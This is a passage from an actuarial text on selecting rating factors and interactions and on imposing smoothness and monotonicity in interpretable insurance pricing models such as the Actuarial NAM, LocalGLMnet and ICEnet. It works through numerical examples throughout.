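The best-known way to get a sparse GLM is the lasso, which limits the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients or, equivalently, adds a penalty proportional to that sum. Suppose three unrelated variables on the same scale have best-fitting coefficients of 0.40, 0.10 and 0.03, and the penalty rate is 0.05. In the simplest case, where the loss is half the squared distance from the best-fitting values, the lasso moves each coefficient 0.05 towards zero, stopping at zero. The coefficients become 0.35, 0.05 and 0, so the third variable drops out of the model. A penalty on the squares of the coefficients would shrink all three without removing any, because that penalty is almost zero for a very small coefficient.

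The lasso also understates the effects it keeps. In the example, the relativity of the first variable falls from 1.49 to 1.42. An actuary can correct this by refitting the model on the remaining variables without the penalty.

Factors with many levels need a different penalty. A factor with 22 regions enters a GLM as 21 coefficients, and the lasso may remove only some of them. This merges those regions with the reference region, but the insurer still has to ask where the customer lives. A grouped penalty treats the 21 coefficients as a block and keeps or removes the whole factor.

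A fused penalty applies to the differences between the coefficients of a factor's levels. If two neighbouring age bands have coefficients of 0.30 and 0.26, a penalty rate of 0.02 on the difference pulls both to 0.28, and they become one band. Regions have no natural order, so the penalty has to cover the difference between every pair, or 231 differences for 22 regions. *Mixture composite regression models with multi-type feature selection* (2021) models claim severity using the lasso for continuous factors and the two kinds of fused penalty for ordered and unordered categories. It refers readers to *Sparse Regression with Multi-type Regularized Feature Modeling* (Devriendt, Antonio and colleagues, 2018) for the construction of each penalty.

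The modeller still has to choose the strength of the penalty, and different strengths can give different models. *Motor Insurance Accidental Damage Claims Modeling with Factor Collapsing* (2017) criticises the usual practice of picking one best model and notes that it remains unclear how to define a group of good ones.

Stepwise selection adds or removes one term at a time. In the forward version, the modeller fits one model for each candidate, keeps the candidate that helps most and repeats the search with the rest. Choosing seven factors from 11 this way takes 56 fits, and choosing five interactions from 21 takes another 95. These fits are quick for a GLM but slow when every term is a neural network, so Laub and colleagues designed a shorter procedure.

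### The Actuarial NAM's three stages

1. **Main effects.** The modeller trains ten models that contain every factor's main effect and no interactions. The ten differ only in their random starting points. The modeller averages the variance of each factor's curve over the ten models and keeps the top K₁ factors.
2. **Interactions.** A new model with only the kept factors provides a baseline loss on the validation data. The modeller then adds one pair of kept factors to this baseline, trains the pair's surface together with the curves of its two factors, and leaves everything else frozen. After doing this separately for each of the K₁(K₁ − 1)/2 pairs, the modeller keeps the K₂ pairs that lowered the validation loss most.
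3. **Joint refit.** The modeller retrains all the chosen terms together. Only at this stage does the training include the penalties for rough curves and for overlap between curves and surfaces.

Laub and colleagues tested the procedure on two simulated datasets of 50,000 claims each, one with much more noise than the other. Claim size depended on eight of the ten inputs, through two main effects and three interactions. In both datasets, the estimated effects of the two irrelevant inputs had almost no variance in the first stage, and the three true interactions ranked highest among the 28 candidates in the second. The test favoured the procedure because the inputs were independent and the true formula had the same additive form as the model.

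The model fitted to the Belgian motor data, with 163,212 policies, includes seven of 11 main effects. It leaves out the type of cover, fleet membership, the use of the car and the policyholder's sex, whose variances were all close to zero. It includes five of the 21 possible pairs: longitude with car age, car power with longitude, fuel with car age, latitude with longitude, and policyholder age with car age.

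Laub and colleagues leave K₁ and K₂ to "qualitative judgment", so two actuaries with the same data could build different models. One of their reasons for stopping at five pairs is also weak. They argue that the model can capture the omitted pairs indirectly, because every factor in the ten best pairs appears in at least one of the five they kept. But an additive model can do this only where the factors are correlated. For example, a surface for longitude and car age plus a surface for policyholder age and car age cannot express an interaction between longitude and policyholder age.

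The second stage may also overstate the value of interactions. Adding a pair also trains the curves of its two factors further, and the pair's own network is much larger than theirs. The validation loss could therefore fall because a main effect has improved. A fairer baseline would retrain the two curves without the surface. The stage also scores each pair alone, so two pairs that explain the same claims can both rank high. The stepwise search by Richman and colleagues avoids this problem.

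### When both main effects are flat

The second stage considers a pair only if both of its main effects survived the first. Statisticians call this rule strong heredity. *A Hierarchical Integrative Group LASSO (HiGLASSO) Framework for Analyzing Environmental Mixtures* (2020) states it for linear models: an interaction can have a nonzero coefficient only if both of its main effects do. Weak heredity requires only one of the main effects to have a nonzero coefficient.

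The rule saves work and prevents an interaction from bringing a dropped factor back into the tariff. *GAMI-Net* (2020), which describes an earlier neural additive model, also defends it as a principle and reports the view that models without it are not sensible. But suppose claim frequency depends on whether the car suits the place, with equal numbers of drivers in each cell:

| | City | Country |
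|---|---|---|
| Small car | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Off-road car | 0.12 | 0.08 |

This is an exclusive-or pattern, because claims are frequent when exactly one of "off-road car" and "country" is true. Claims average 0.10 for each type of car and for each location. A model with only main effects therefore learns two flat curves, so the first stage drops both factors and the second never tries the pair. Weak heredity fails too, because the first stage keeps neither factor. The insurer then charges everyone for 0.10 claims, which is 25% too much for drivers whose cars suit the place and about 17% too little for the others.

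Real portfolios are rarely this balanced. If 80% of city drivers but only half of country drivers had small cars, the city would average 0.088 claims and the country 0.100, and place would have a visible main effect. A main effect can still be too weak to be selected, and Agrawal and Broderick warn that heredity rules perform poorly when main effects are weak. In the Belgian data, dropping four factors left 34 of the 55 possible pairs untested. Testing them would have taken 34 more short training runs, which seems like little extra work to check the assumption.

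### Where a dropped factor goes

When an insurer removes a factor, its effect can move into a correlated one. Suppose living in a city multiplies claims by 1.30 and having no garage multiplies them by 1.20, and that 80% of city drivers and 30% of country drivers have no garage. If the insurer stops asking about garages, the city relativity rises to 1.30 × 1.16 / 1.06 = 1.42. The shorter tariff is easier to read, but its city relativity now reflects both location and parking, so city drivers with a garage pay partly for the higher risk of those without one.

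A factor can also look unnecessary because other factors already capture its effect. The flat curve for sex in the Belgian model means that sex adds little once the other factors are present, which would also be true if car power already reflected the difference between men and women. A supervisor therefore cannot rule out that prices depend indirectly on a factor just because the model omits it.

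### Removing terms

Dropping a factor and refitting the model is one way to measure the factor's importance, and it also tests whether the tariff is short enough. If removing a term does not raise the validation loss, the insurer can leave it out. The insurer should remove one term at a time and repeat the test after each removal, because two close substitutes can each look dispensable when the model needs one of them.

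Small changes in the loss may be due to chance. In *LocalGLMnet*, Richman and Wüthrich (2021) removed two factors from a neural network for French motor claims, and its test deviance fell from 23.945 to 23.912 (in hundredths). They took this to confirm that the factors were unnecessary. The improvement of 0.033 is not much larger than the standard deviation of 0.025 between single fits of the pairwise network on the same policies. They also measured the improvement on the test data, which should not influence the choice of model.

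### A random rating factor as a yardstick

Richman and Wüthrich needed a way to decide which factors to remove. Their network, the LocalGLMnet, has the form of a GLM, except that each coefficient can vary from customer to customer:

g(μ) = β₀ + Σ βⱼ(x) xⱼ

If factor j is irrelevant, βⱼ(x) should be zero for every customer, but random variation in the claims keeps the fitted value from being exactly zero. Adding a column of random numbers unrelated to claims and fitting the network with it shows how far chance alone moves a coefficient. If s is the standard deviation of that column's coefficient across customers, the band from −3.29 s to +3.29 s should contain 99.9% of the coefficients of an irrelevant factor. All factors must be on the same scale for this comparison to work.

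A simulation with 100,000 records used one irrelevant input as the reference, with a standard deviation of 0.046 and a band of about ±0.15. A second irrelevant input stayed inside the band despite a correlation of 0.5 with a relevant input, while the six relevant inputs went outside it.

For the French data, Richman and Wüthrich added two random columns, one uniform and one normal, whose standard deviations were 0.052 and 0.048. Five of the seven numeric and yes-or-no factors were clearly outside the band. Area code had 97.1% of its coefficients inside the band, and vehicle power had 98.1%. The strict test would have kept both factors because these figures are below 99.9%, but Richman and Wüthrich dropped them. They explained that population density almost completely determines area code, so any effect of area code can still act through density.

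The same idea could replace some of the judgement in the Actuarial NAM's first stage. Laub and colleagues kept fuel because its variance, though low, was "non-negligible". If they had added a few random columns to the ten models, they could have compared fuel's variance with the variance that chance produces. But with hundreds of thousands of policies, a factor can have more variance than a random column and still be too weak to matter.

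### Choosing the same terms again

An insurer should also repeat the whole selection on different samples of policies and report how often each term survives. *Beyond Interaction Scores* (Gao and Sun, 2026) develops a stricter version for interactions. It trains two boosting machines on separate data, extracts each pair's interaction surface without its main effects, and checks on further data how much of the first machine's surface the second reproduces. It keeps a pair only if the second machine reproduces at least about a quarter of the surface and the reproduced part exceeds 2% of the spread of the predictions.

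They repeated this on five splits of the French data. Of the 36 possible pairs, 11 survived in at least four splits. Car age and region was the fourth strongest pair on average but never survived, because the second machine reproduced at most 21% of its pattern. In the split they examined closely, the two machines had learned conflicting regional corrections for new cars from the few such cars in each region.

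Three of the 11 recurring pairs involve vehicle power, one of the two factors that Richman and Wüthrich dropped. An insurer that also dropped it and then applied strong heredity would not have tested these pairs. They are among the weaker pairs on the list, which may be why the network lost no accuracy without vehicle power.

Gao and Sun also tested how well validation loss works for choosing pairs. In a simulation with 50 inputs and three true interactions, they ranked the pairs with FAST and used validation loss to choose how many to keep, up to 20. Every run kept 20 pairs, 17 of them false. Across their simulations, most of the false pairs contained an input with a main effect, and the pair's surface helped to fit the part of that effect that the input's curve had missed. This makes a better baseline more important in the Actuarial NAM's second stage.

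To measure how much a short list worsens performance on real data, they added pairs to an additive model and scored it on test data, where lower scores are better. The credit datasets contain 10,459 loan applications and 30,000 cardholders.

| Pairs added | French motor, deviance | Loan applications, log loss | Card holders, log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3128 | 0.5508 | 0.4312 |
| Only pairs that replicated | 0.3095 (12 pairs) | 0.5508 (2 pairs) | 0.4303 (5 pairs) |
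| All pairs | 0.3091 (36 pairs) | 0.5915 (253 pairs) | 0.4421 (253 pairs) |

For French motor insurance, a third of the pairs gave about 90% of the improvement. For the loans and cards, adding every pair made the predictions worse. But the short lists of pairs for credit were unstable. The overlap between lists from different splits (the pairs in both lists as a share of the pairs in either) averaged 5% for the loan applications and 21% for the card holders, so a lender would do better to leave out nearly all of these pairs.

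Replication can keep false pairs when factors are correlated. In 19 of 20 runs of a simulation with one true pair and noisy copies of its two inputs, the method kept the true pair and two false pairs made from the copies. The number of pairs kept also depends on the amount of data. With 20,000 French policies per model, about seven pairs survived instead of 12, so a small insurer would get a sparser tariff than a large one even if their customers behaved identically.

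The 2% threshold is also a judgement. Raising it to 5% cuts the French list from 12 pairs to about five and leaves no pairs for loan applications. But in the French data, 2% of the spread corresponds to a change of about 1.2% in the claim rate, and actuaries can discuss whether an effect of that size deserves its own chart. They would have no such figure with a rule that keeps the top five pairs.

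## Smoothness

A tariff with only seven curves can still be hard to defend if the curves are jagged, so Laub and colleagues ask that the prediction vary smoothly as certain rating factors change. One reason is commercial. Richman and Wüthrich (2024), in *Smoothness and monotonicity constraints for neural networks using ICEnet*, point out that insurers struggle to explain why a customer's price rises one year and falls the next, and that answering complaints about these changes costs money.

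The other reason is that jagged curves often come from thin data. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 policy years at each age and an average of 0.1 claims per policy year. It expects about 100 claims at each age, and chance alone typically moves that number by about 10, or 10%. If the model charges 25-year-olds 4% more than 24-year-olds, the difference may be entirely due to chance.

### What counts as smooth

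Suppose the log relativities at ages 23 to 27 are 0.50, 0.42, 0.46, 0.30 and 0.26. With a base price of 500, the customer pays 824, 761, 792, 675 and 648. The price rises 4% at 25 and falls 15% at 26.

"Smooth" could mean that the curve is continuous, so that a tiny change in age makes only a tiny change in price. A decision tree is discontinuous at every split. But continuity is a weak requirement. For example, straight lines drawn between the five points make a continuous curve, and the customer still pays 15% less at 26.

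A stricter definition limits the change per step, like the earlier 5% limit on the effect of one more year of age. Another requires low curvature, meaning that the change should be about the same from year to year. Second differences, the differences between successive yearly changes, measure curvature. In the example, the yearly changes are −0.08, +0.04, −0.16 and −0.04, so the second differences are 0.12, −0.20 and 0.12, and their absolute values add up to 0.44. A straight line between the same endpoints falls by 0.06 every year, so its total is zero.

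A curve can do well on one measure and badly on the other:

| Log relativities, ages 23 to 27 | Largest yearly price change | Sum of absolute second differences |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.42, 0.46, 0.30, 0.26 | −14.8% | 0.44 |
| 0.50, 0.44, 0.38, 0.32, 0.26 | −5.8% | 0 |
| 0.98, 0.80, 0.62, 0.44, 0.26 | −16.5% | 0 |
| 0.40, 0.42, 0.40, 0.42, 0.40 | 2.0% | 0.12 |

The curve in the third row is a straight line, yet the price falls by a sixth every year. The curve in the last row never moves by more than 2%, but it changes direction at every birthday.

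### From mortality tables to splines

Actuaries have long smoothed tables of death rates, a process they call "graduation". In 1922 Whittaker, in *On a New Method of Graduation*, defined a smooth series as one with very small third differences, which are found by taking the differences between successive values, then repeating the step twice on the results. His method replaces the raw rates with ones that stay close to the data and have a small sum of squared third differences. He justified this by probability, arguing that actuaries have good reason, before seeing any data, to believe that the true rates are smooth and that the irregularities are accidental.

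Whittaker's example used women who held government annuities. Their raw death rates at ages 54, 55 and 56 were 1,772, 1,548 and 2,022 per 100,000, and one version of the smoothed table gives 1,734, 1,815 and 1,892. Whittaker added that how far an actuary may depart from the data "varies greatly from one problem to another".

Actuaries in France and the United States still use the method widely, according to Biessy (2023), in *Revisiting Whittaker-Henderson Smoothing*. With second differences, the modern formula is:

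minimise Σ wᵢ(yᵢ − θᵢ)² + λ Σ (θᵢ₊₁ − 2θᵢ + θᵢ₋₁)²

Here yᵢ is the raw value at age i, θᵢ is the smoothed value, wᵢ is a weight and λ sets the amount of smoothing. The weights should be the inverses of the variances, so an age with few claims has little weight and its neighbours largely determine its smoothed value. With equal weights and λ = 1, the five log relativities in the example become 0.498, 0.450, 0.403, 0.330 and 0.258. The price no longer rises at 25, and the largest yearly change falls from 14.8% to 7.1%.

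Choosing λ is harder. Biessy reports that actuaries long chose it by looking at graphs, and that a common form of cross-validation can leave the result much too rough. In *Supervising the Chain Ladder*, Marais and Grove (2026) discuss claims reserving, the task of estimating what past accidents will still cost. They say held-out data can help set the strength of an adjustment that corrects for noise in past data, but the actuary has to declare the strength of one that rests on a belief past data cannot confirm. Smoothing a price curve can be either kind of adjustment. Held-out claims can show how much of a curve's jaggedness is noise, but not how large a price change a customer will accept.

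GAMs smooth their curves using a related idea. *Flexible Smoothing with B-splines and Penalties* (Eilers and Marx, 1996) traces the usual penalty for splines, which are curves made of short polynomial pieces, to Reinsch (1967). That penalty is the integral of the squared second derivative, the continuous counterpart of squared second differences. The paper's own method, P-splines, instead penalizes differences in the coefficients of neighbouring pieces.

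The order of the differences matters when the smoothing is strong. A penalty on second differences pushes the curve towards a straight line, while one on third differences pushes it towards a parabola. Strong enough smoothing with second differences would therefore erase the rise in motor claims among old drivers, while third differences could preserve it.

### The Actuarial NAM's penalty

Laub and colleagues use second differences but take their absolute values instead of squaring them:

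penalty = ω Σₛ Σᵢ |s(xᵢ₊₁) − 2s(xᵢ) + s(xᵢ₋₁)| / h²

The first sum runs over the curves that must be smooth, and the second over 1,000 evenly spaced points on each curve. The distance between neighbouring points is h, and ω is the penalty weight. The formula replaces the integral of the absolute second derivative, which is hard to compute for a neural network.

Absolute and squared penalties favour different curves. The table compares a few shapes on the link scale, with one point per year of age:

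| Shape | Sum of absolute second differences | Sum of squared second differences |
|---|---|---|
| The slope changes by 0.12 at one age | 0.12 | 0.0144 |
| The slope changes by 0.03 at each of four ages | 0.12 | 0.0036 |
| The curve jumps by 0.40 in one year | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| The curve rises by 0.40 over four years | 0.20 | 0.02 |

The absolute penalty is the same for one sharp corner and a gradual bend, while the squared penalty is four times as high for the corner. So absolute penalties tend to produce straight stretches joined at a few corners, and squared penalties tend to produce curves that bend a little everywhere. A curve with corners can be easier to put into words ("2% less each year until 45, then level"). Both penalties discourage jumps, the squared one much more strongly.

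As printed, the formula also smooths some factors more than others. Laub and colleagues measure each numeric factor in standard deviations and use a single weight ω for all of them. If two curves have the same shape but one covers a range twice as long, the longer curve's penalty is a quarter as large. An insurer using the formula should rescale the factors to the same range or give each its own weight.

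Laub and colleagues judged that the penalised curves for the Belgian motor data were free of unnecessary jaggedness. They could not compare the curves with the true ones, which they knew only for their simulated claims. In the simulations, the smoothing was too strong when the claims had little noise and too weak when they had a lot. It flattened turning points mainly in a curve with about two and a half waves across its range.

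The search for settings may have contributed to both errors. Laub and colleagues tried 20 combinations of eight settings for each dataset, so they tested at most 20 values of the penalty's weight, each with a different network.

The surfaces for pairs of factors were also more jagged than the true ones at both noise levels. The penalty does not cover them because Laub and colleagues feared that too many penalty terms would make the predictions worse. Biessy describes a version of Whittaker's method for surfaces, which penalises the differences along every row and column, with one weight for each direction. For five surfaces on 50-by-50 grids, an insurer would evaluate 12,500 points, against 6,000 for six curves, so computation is a smaller obstacle than choosing up to ten more weights.

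### Smoothing a full neural network

Richman and Wüthrich's ICEnet applies the smoothness penalty to a neural network's predictions, because an ordinary network has no separate curve for age that could be smoothed. For each policy, it makes copies that differ only in the driver's age, one for every age in the data, and runs them through the network. The predictions form a curve that shows how this customer's claim frequency would change with age. ICEnet adds the squared third differences along the curve to the training loss. It does the same for the other factors that have to be smooth, with a separate weight for each factor.

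On the French motor data, Richman and Wüthrich smoothed five factors: driver's age, car age, car power, bonus-malus level and population density. This added about 234 million artificial records to the 610,206 real ones. Training took 12 minutes on a graphics processor, while the plain network took 3 minutes on an ordinary processor. After trying values until the curves looked acceptable, they gave driver's age a weight of 10 and the other factors a weight of 1.

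Smoothing barely reduced accuracy. Over ten fits, the average test deviance (in hundredths) was 23.88 with the smoothness penalty and 23.87 without it, a gap smaller than the variation between fits. Averaging the ten networks' predictions gave deviances of 23.85 with the penalty and 23.83 without it. The shapes of the curves also varied less between fits with the penalty, so an insurer would have less to re-explain after a refit.

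Stronger penalties cost more. Richman and Wüthrich also trained networks with one weight for all the penalties, including those that make some curves rise:

| Weight of every penalty | Test deviance (hundredths) |
|---|---|
| No penalties | 23.829 |
| 0.001 | 23.837 |
| 1 | 23.840 |
| 10 | 23.947 |
| 100 | 24.099 |
| 1,000 | 24.375 |
| 100,000 | 25.018 |

At a weight of 100, the network predicts no better than the GLM that scored 24.102 in the first comparison of models on these data. A weight of 1 performed best on the validation data.

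Richman and Wüthrich warn that badly chosen weights may leave the curves rough. They therefore scored smoothness separately for each test policy. Smoothing barely changed most scores, but it made some policies' very rough curves much smoother. An average curve could have hidden these cases. The smoothed network is still a black box, since each customer has a different curve for age and no chart accounts for the whole price.

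### When the jump is real

Some risks change abruptly. Suppose a country lets 16- and 17-year-olds drive only with a parent in the car, and claims jump on the 18th birthday. The true log relativities are 0 at ages 16 and 17, and 0.40 at 18 and 19. Whittaker's method with second differences, equal weights and λ = 1 smooths these to −0.036, 0.109, 0.291 and 0.436. An insurer using the smoothed values charges 17-year-olds about 12% too much and 18-year-olds about 10% too little, however much data it has on either group.

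A bonus scale can have the same effect. If the scale stops at a lowest level, drivers with 15 accident-free years share that level with drivers who have 40, and claims there may be much lower than at the next level up. At the other end of the French scale, Richman and Wüthrich's unsmoothed curve rises almost vertically, while the smoothed curve is much flatter. They attribute this to the large penalty on such a steep rise and to the small amount of data at the highest levels. The ICEnet also measures roughness in claims per year, not on the link scale, so a 10% bump counts 100 times as much for a customer with 0.40 expected claims as for one with 0.04. If the steep rise is real, the smoothed model undercharges the worst drivers.

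The objection is a reason not to require every curve to be smooth, but it still allows an insurer to require smoothness for some factors. Laub and colleagues' requirement covers only "certain rating factors". Richman and Wüthrich consider smoothness most important for driver's age, car age and bonus-malus level, because these are likely to change each year while the customer keeps the policy. Smoothness has no meaning for car brands, which have no natural order. If an insurer can identify the cause of a jump, such as a licensing rule, it can smooth the curve separately on each side of the jump.

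### A limit on premium changes

Curves that look smooth can still add up to a rough premium. Suppose when a customer and the car both get a year older, the curve for the customer's age falls by 0.02 and the curve for car age falls by 0.01. If three interaction surfaces involving car age rise by 0.03, 0.02 and 0.05, the sum is +0.07 and the premium goes up by 7.3%. Neither curve shows this increase. The Actuarial NAM for the Belgian data has three surfaces that involve car age, and it applies no smoothness penalty to them.

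The test therefore has to use the premium, with every interaction included. An insurer could adopt a rule like this one:

*For every policy in force on 1 January, raise one factor by one unit, keep the others fixed and recalculate the premium. One year of driver's age may change it by at most 8% below 30 and 5% from 30 on. One year of car age may change it by at most 5%. Then make the driver and the car a year older together, and allow at most 8%. List every exception in advance, with its cause.*

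In the example with five ages, the raw curve fails because it drops 14.8% at 26, and the smoothed curve passes because its largest change is 7.1%. Even the straight line would fail a limit of 5% at every age, although few customers would complain about a price that falls by 5.8% each year. A stricter limit can work for another kind of insurance, since no birthday after 21 adds more than 5% on the American health insurance age curve.

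The insurer also has to choose the units. A year is an obvious unit for age, but one more inhabitant per square kilometre is too small a change to be informative, so the rule might use a 10% increase for population density.

Checking the current portfolio doesn't cover combinations of factors that no customer has yet. With an additive model, the insurer can cover these too by adding up the largest one-unit step in each chart that contains a given factor. A one-unit change in that factor can't change any customer's premium by more than this total, though the limit may be far above any change that actually occurs. With a black box, the insurer can only test more combinations.

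## Monotonicity

A smooth price curve can still slope the wrong way and charge drivers less as their claims record gets worse. A monotonic model avoids this for any factor with a known direction. *Why Groups Matter* (2024) gives the usual definition. Divide a customer's data into one factor, xᵢ, and everything else. The model f never falls as xᵢ increases if

f(xᵢ, everything else) ≤ f(xᵢ + c, everything else)

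for every customer and every c above zero. If the factor should lower the price, the inequality points the other way.

This definition holds everything else fixed, so portfolio averages can mislead. If drivers with bad records live mostly in quiet rural areas, the average premium may fall as records worsen, even though every driver would pay more with a worse record. A flat curve also counts as monotonic, so a tariff that ignores claims records is monotonic in them. It makes no difference whether the curve is on the link scale or in money, because a higher value on the link scale always means a higher price.

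### Comparing two factors

Sometimes people also know which of two factors should matter more. Chen and Ye (2023), in *How to Address Monotonicity for Model Risk Management?*, call this pairwise monotonicity and define a weak and a strong version. Let β be the more serious factor and γ the less serious one. The condition is

f(β, γ + c) ≤ f(β + c, γ)

with the rest of the customer's data unchanged. In words, adding c to the serious factor must raise the predicted risk at least as much as adding c to the other one. Strong pairwise monotonicity requires this at all values of β and γ. Weak pairwise monotonicity requires it only where β and γ start out equal.

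Recent and old late payments call for the weak version. For an applicant with no late payments, adding one from the last two years should count at least as much as adding an older one. For applicants who already have several, the comparison is less clear. Chen and Ye (2022), in *Monotonic Neural Additive Models*, give the example of credit enquiries, the records left when people apply for loans. They see no clear reason why five recent enquiries must be riskier than two recent and three old ones, since each further recent enquiry may add less risk than the one before.

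The length of a delay calls for the strong version. A payment 60 days late is worse than one 30 days late, however many of each the applicant already has. In their 2023 paper, Chen and Ye fitted an additive network to a public credit dataset under the weak rule only. Its curves add these amounts to the log-odds of default:

| Number of late payments | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 to 59 days late | 0 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
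| 60 to 89 days late | 0 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| 90 days late or more | 0 | 1.7 | 2.2 |

Suppose an applicant has one late payment in each of the two longer categories and a new bill that is now a month overdue. Paying the bill now gives 0.8 + 1.4 + 1.7 = 3.9. Waiting another month moves it into the 60-to-89-day category and gives 0 + 1.7 + 1.7 = 3.4. Paying later therefore lowers the applicant's estimated odds of default by 39%.

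The additive form causes this problem. Under the strong rule, the smallest step on the curve for 60 to 89 days (0.3) would have to be at least as large as the largest step on the curve for 30 to 59 days (0.8). Chen and Ye prove that if the curve for the more serious delinquency is flat at any point, the curve for the less serious one must be flat everywhere. Curves for late payments usually flatten because the first late payment is the most informative. Chen and Ye therefore put the three counts into one joint term, which gives 3.1 for paying now and 3.2 for waiting. The new model ranked borrowers slightly better than the additive one, but its joint term depends on three factors and cannot be shown on one heatmap.

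Recoding the inputs can avoid the joint term. Suppose the lender keeps separate counts of payments at least 30, at least 60 and at least 90 days late. If the borrower waits another month, the first count stays at three and the second rises from two to three. In an additive model whose three curves never fall, waiting can never improve the score.

### When an interaction reverses a rising curve

A rising main effect does not guarantee a rising price. Suppose the main-effect curve for bonus-malus level rises by 0.02 per level on the log scale, and the interaction surface for bonus-malus level and car age falls by 0.03 per level for new cars. The log of the price for a new car then falls by 0.01 per level. A driver who paid 600 to insure a new car pays 571 after their record worsens by five levels, while a driver who paid 600 for an older car, where the surface is flat, pays 663 after the same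 change. An actuary who checked only the main-effect curve would miss the falling price for new cars and approve the tariff.

The condition has to cover every term that contains the factor. For each level a and each combination of the other factors,

[fᵢ(a + 1) − fᵢ(a)] + Σⱼ [fᵢⱼ(a + 1, xⱼ) − fᵢⱼ(a, xⱼ)] ≥ 0

For a factor that varies continuously, the same condition requires the slopes of its curve and all its surfaces to add up to at least zero. This is easy to check in an additive model with pairs, because each surface contains a different partner factor. Between each pair of adjacent levels, a validator finds the steepest fall on each surface and adds these to the change in the curve. With 23 levels and three surfaces of 50 partner values each, this takes 3,300 subtractions instead of checking 2.75 million combinations, and the answer is exact.

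Requiring every chart to rise on its own guarantees a monotonic model, but it rules out good models. For example, the function x₁·x₂ never falls when either input goes from 0 to 1, but its pure pair term, (x₁ − 0.5)(x₂ − 0.5), falls from +0.25 to −0.25 as x₁ goes from 0 to 1 while x₂ is 0. The main effect of x₁ rises by 0.5 over the same step, which exactly cancels the fall.

Such falls are unavoidable after purification, which leaves in a surface only what the main effects cannot express. If the two factors are unrelated in the portfolio, a purified surface's steps along one factor average zero across the other factor's values. If none of these steps is negative, they must all be zero, so a purified surface that never falls contains no interaction. The insurer should therefore apply the rule to the sum of the terms.

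Laub and colleagues avoided the issue in their Belgian model because none of the five pairs they kept includes bonus-malus level. The rising curve for bonus-malus level is therefore enough to make the predicted claim frequency rise with it. The issue would be harder to avoid with French motor data, where the most useful pairs that Richman and colleagues found combine bonus-malus level with vehicle brand, region or driver's age.

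The premium also depends on claim severity. If the frequency model adds 0.02 per level and a separate severity model subtracts 0.03, perhaps because drivers with many claims mostly have small ones, the pure premium falls by about 1% per level. The insurer needs to add the steps of both models before it can promise anything about the price.

### Building monotonicity into a model

Penalties are the simplest method. In their 2022 paper, Chen and Ye measure the slope at evenly spaced points on each curve and add λ × max(0, −slope)² to the training loss. A rising stretch costs nothing, and a falling one costs the square of its steepness. They start with λ at zero, train the network, and raise λ and retrain for as long as violations remain. A second penalty handles the pairwise rule. (The printed procedure stops once either penalty reaches zero, so anyone copying it should wait for both.)

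As the earlier bonus-malus example showed, a penalty for violating monotonicity does not guarantee a monotonic curve. Repeated retraining reduces this problem considerably, but only at the points where the modeller measures the slope, so the curve can still dip between them.

*What's the Price of Monotonicity?* (Koklev, 2025) describes how XGBoost and LightGBM enforce monotonicity by limiting both the splits a tree may make and the values it may assign. Suppose predictions should rise with bonus-malus level, and a possible split gives 0.02 to drivers below level 70 and 0.06 to the rest. The library may use this split because the values are in the right order. It would discard a split that gave 0.06 to the lower levels and 0.02 to the higher ones.

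A later split on car age could still break the order by giving 0.09 to new cars in the lower group. The library therefore also sets a bound between the two values, for example at their midpoint, 0.04. No value in the lower group may go above the bound, and none in the higher group may go below it. Each tree is then monotonic, and so is the sum of the trees. The bound is stricter than necessary, because 0.09 for new cars in the lower group would preserve the order if new cars in the higher group got 0.12.

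An average of several monotonic models is also monotonic, whether the models are averaged on the link scale or in money. Monotonicity is therefore more robust than a limit to pairwise interactions, which averaging can break.

Laub and colleagues use a lattice, which is a grid of fitted values with straight-line interpolation between them. For one factor, the lattice is a curve made of straight segments. For two factors, the value at a point inside a grid cell is

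m = (1 − u)(1 − v)λ₀₀ + u(1 − v)λ₁₀ + (1 − u)vλ₀₁ + uvλ₁₁

The four λs are the fitted values at the corners of the cell, and u and v measure how far across the cell the customer lies in each direction, from 0 to 1. As u increases, m changes at the rate (1 − v)(λ₁₀ − λ₀₀) + v(λ₁₁ − λ₀₁). If λ₁₀ ≥ λ₀₀ and λ₁₁ ≥ λ₀₁, this rate is at least zero everywhere in the cell, so m cannot fall as u increases.

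Training does not keep them in order by itself. After each small adjustment of the parameters, Laub and colleagues replace the lattice values with the closest set that obeys the rules. They find it with an algorithm that the statistician Richard Dykstra published in 1983. Suppose a small lattice has three vertices for the claims record and two for the car, and the last adjustment left these values on the link scale:

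| | Good record | Middling record | Bad record |
|---|---|---|---|
| New car | 0.180 | 0.120 | 0.060 |
| Old car | 0.050 | 0.150 | 0.350 |

The values for old cars already rise, so they stay as they are. For new cars, the value for good must not exceed the value for middling, and the value for middling must not exceed the value for bad. Dykstra's algorithm enforces these two rules one at a time. When two neighbouring values break a rule, the algorithm replaces both with their average and stores the changes. It undoes those changes before applying that rule again in the next round.

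| New cars | Good | Middling | Bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.180 | 0.120 | 0.060 |
| Round 1, good ≤ middling | 0.150 | 0.150 | 0.060 |
| Round 1, middling ≤ bad | 0.150 | 0.105 | 0.105 |
| Round 2, good ≤ middling | 0.128 | 0.128 | 0.105 |
| Round 2, middling ≤ bad | 0.128 | 0.116 | 0.116 |
| After many rounds | 0.120 | 0.120 | 0.120 |

In round 2, for example, the algorithm first undoes its earlier changes of −0.03 to good and +0.03 to middling. Good goes from 0.150 to 0.180 and middling from 0.105 to 0.075, and their average is 0.1275. Undoing earlier changes ensures that the process ends at the permitted values closest to the starting ones, not just at any permitted values. A customer with a new car now pays the same whatever their record. A customer halfway between a middling and a bad record, with a car a quarter of the way from new to old, gets 0.75 × 0.120 + 0.25 × 0.250 = 0.1525,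 a relativity of 1.16.

In this example, each round shrinks the gap between neighbours to a quarter of its size, so the 10 rounds that Laub and colleagues use reduce it to less than a millionth of the original. Longer grids converge more slowly, so after training a validator should confirm that each value is at least as high as the one before. This takes nine subtractions for a curve with ten vertices.

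### Verifying a trained network

An ordinary neural network has no list of ordered values to inspect, and a test on existing customers misses combinations of factors that none of them has. Chen and Ye review a method that searches all possible inputs for the lowest slope of the price with respect to a factor that should never lower it. If each unit in the network outputs zero up to a threshold and then rises in a straight line, the slope is constant wherever the same units are on. Mixed-integer linear programming can search these on/off patterns without listing them all. If the lowest slope is zero or more, the network is monotonic in that factor for every input in the range. Otherwise, the search finds a hypothetical customer whose price moves the wrong way.

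The number of patterns can double with every additional unit, so the search may become impractical for large networks. It also requires activation functions made of straight segments, while Chen and Ye used curved ones. Each of their small networks takes only one factor, so they checked a fine grid of points across its range instead of searching. This is a very good check but not a proof.

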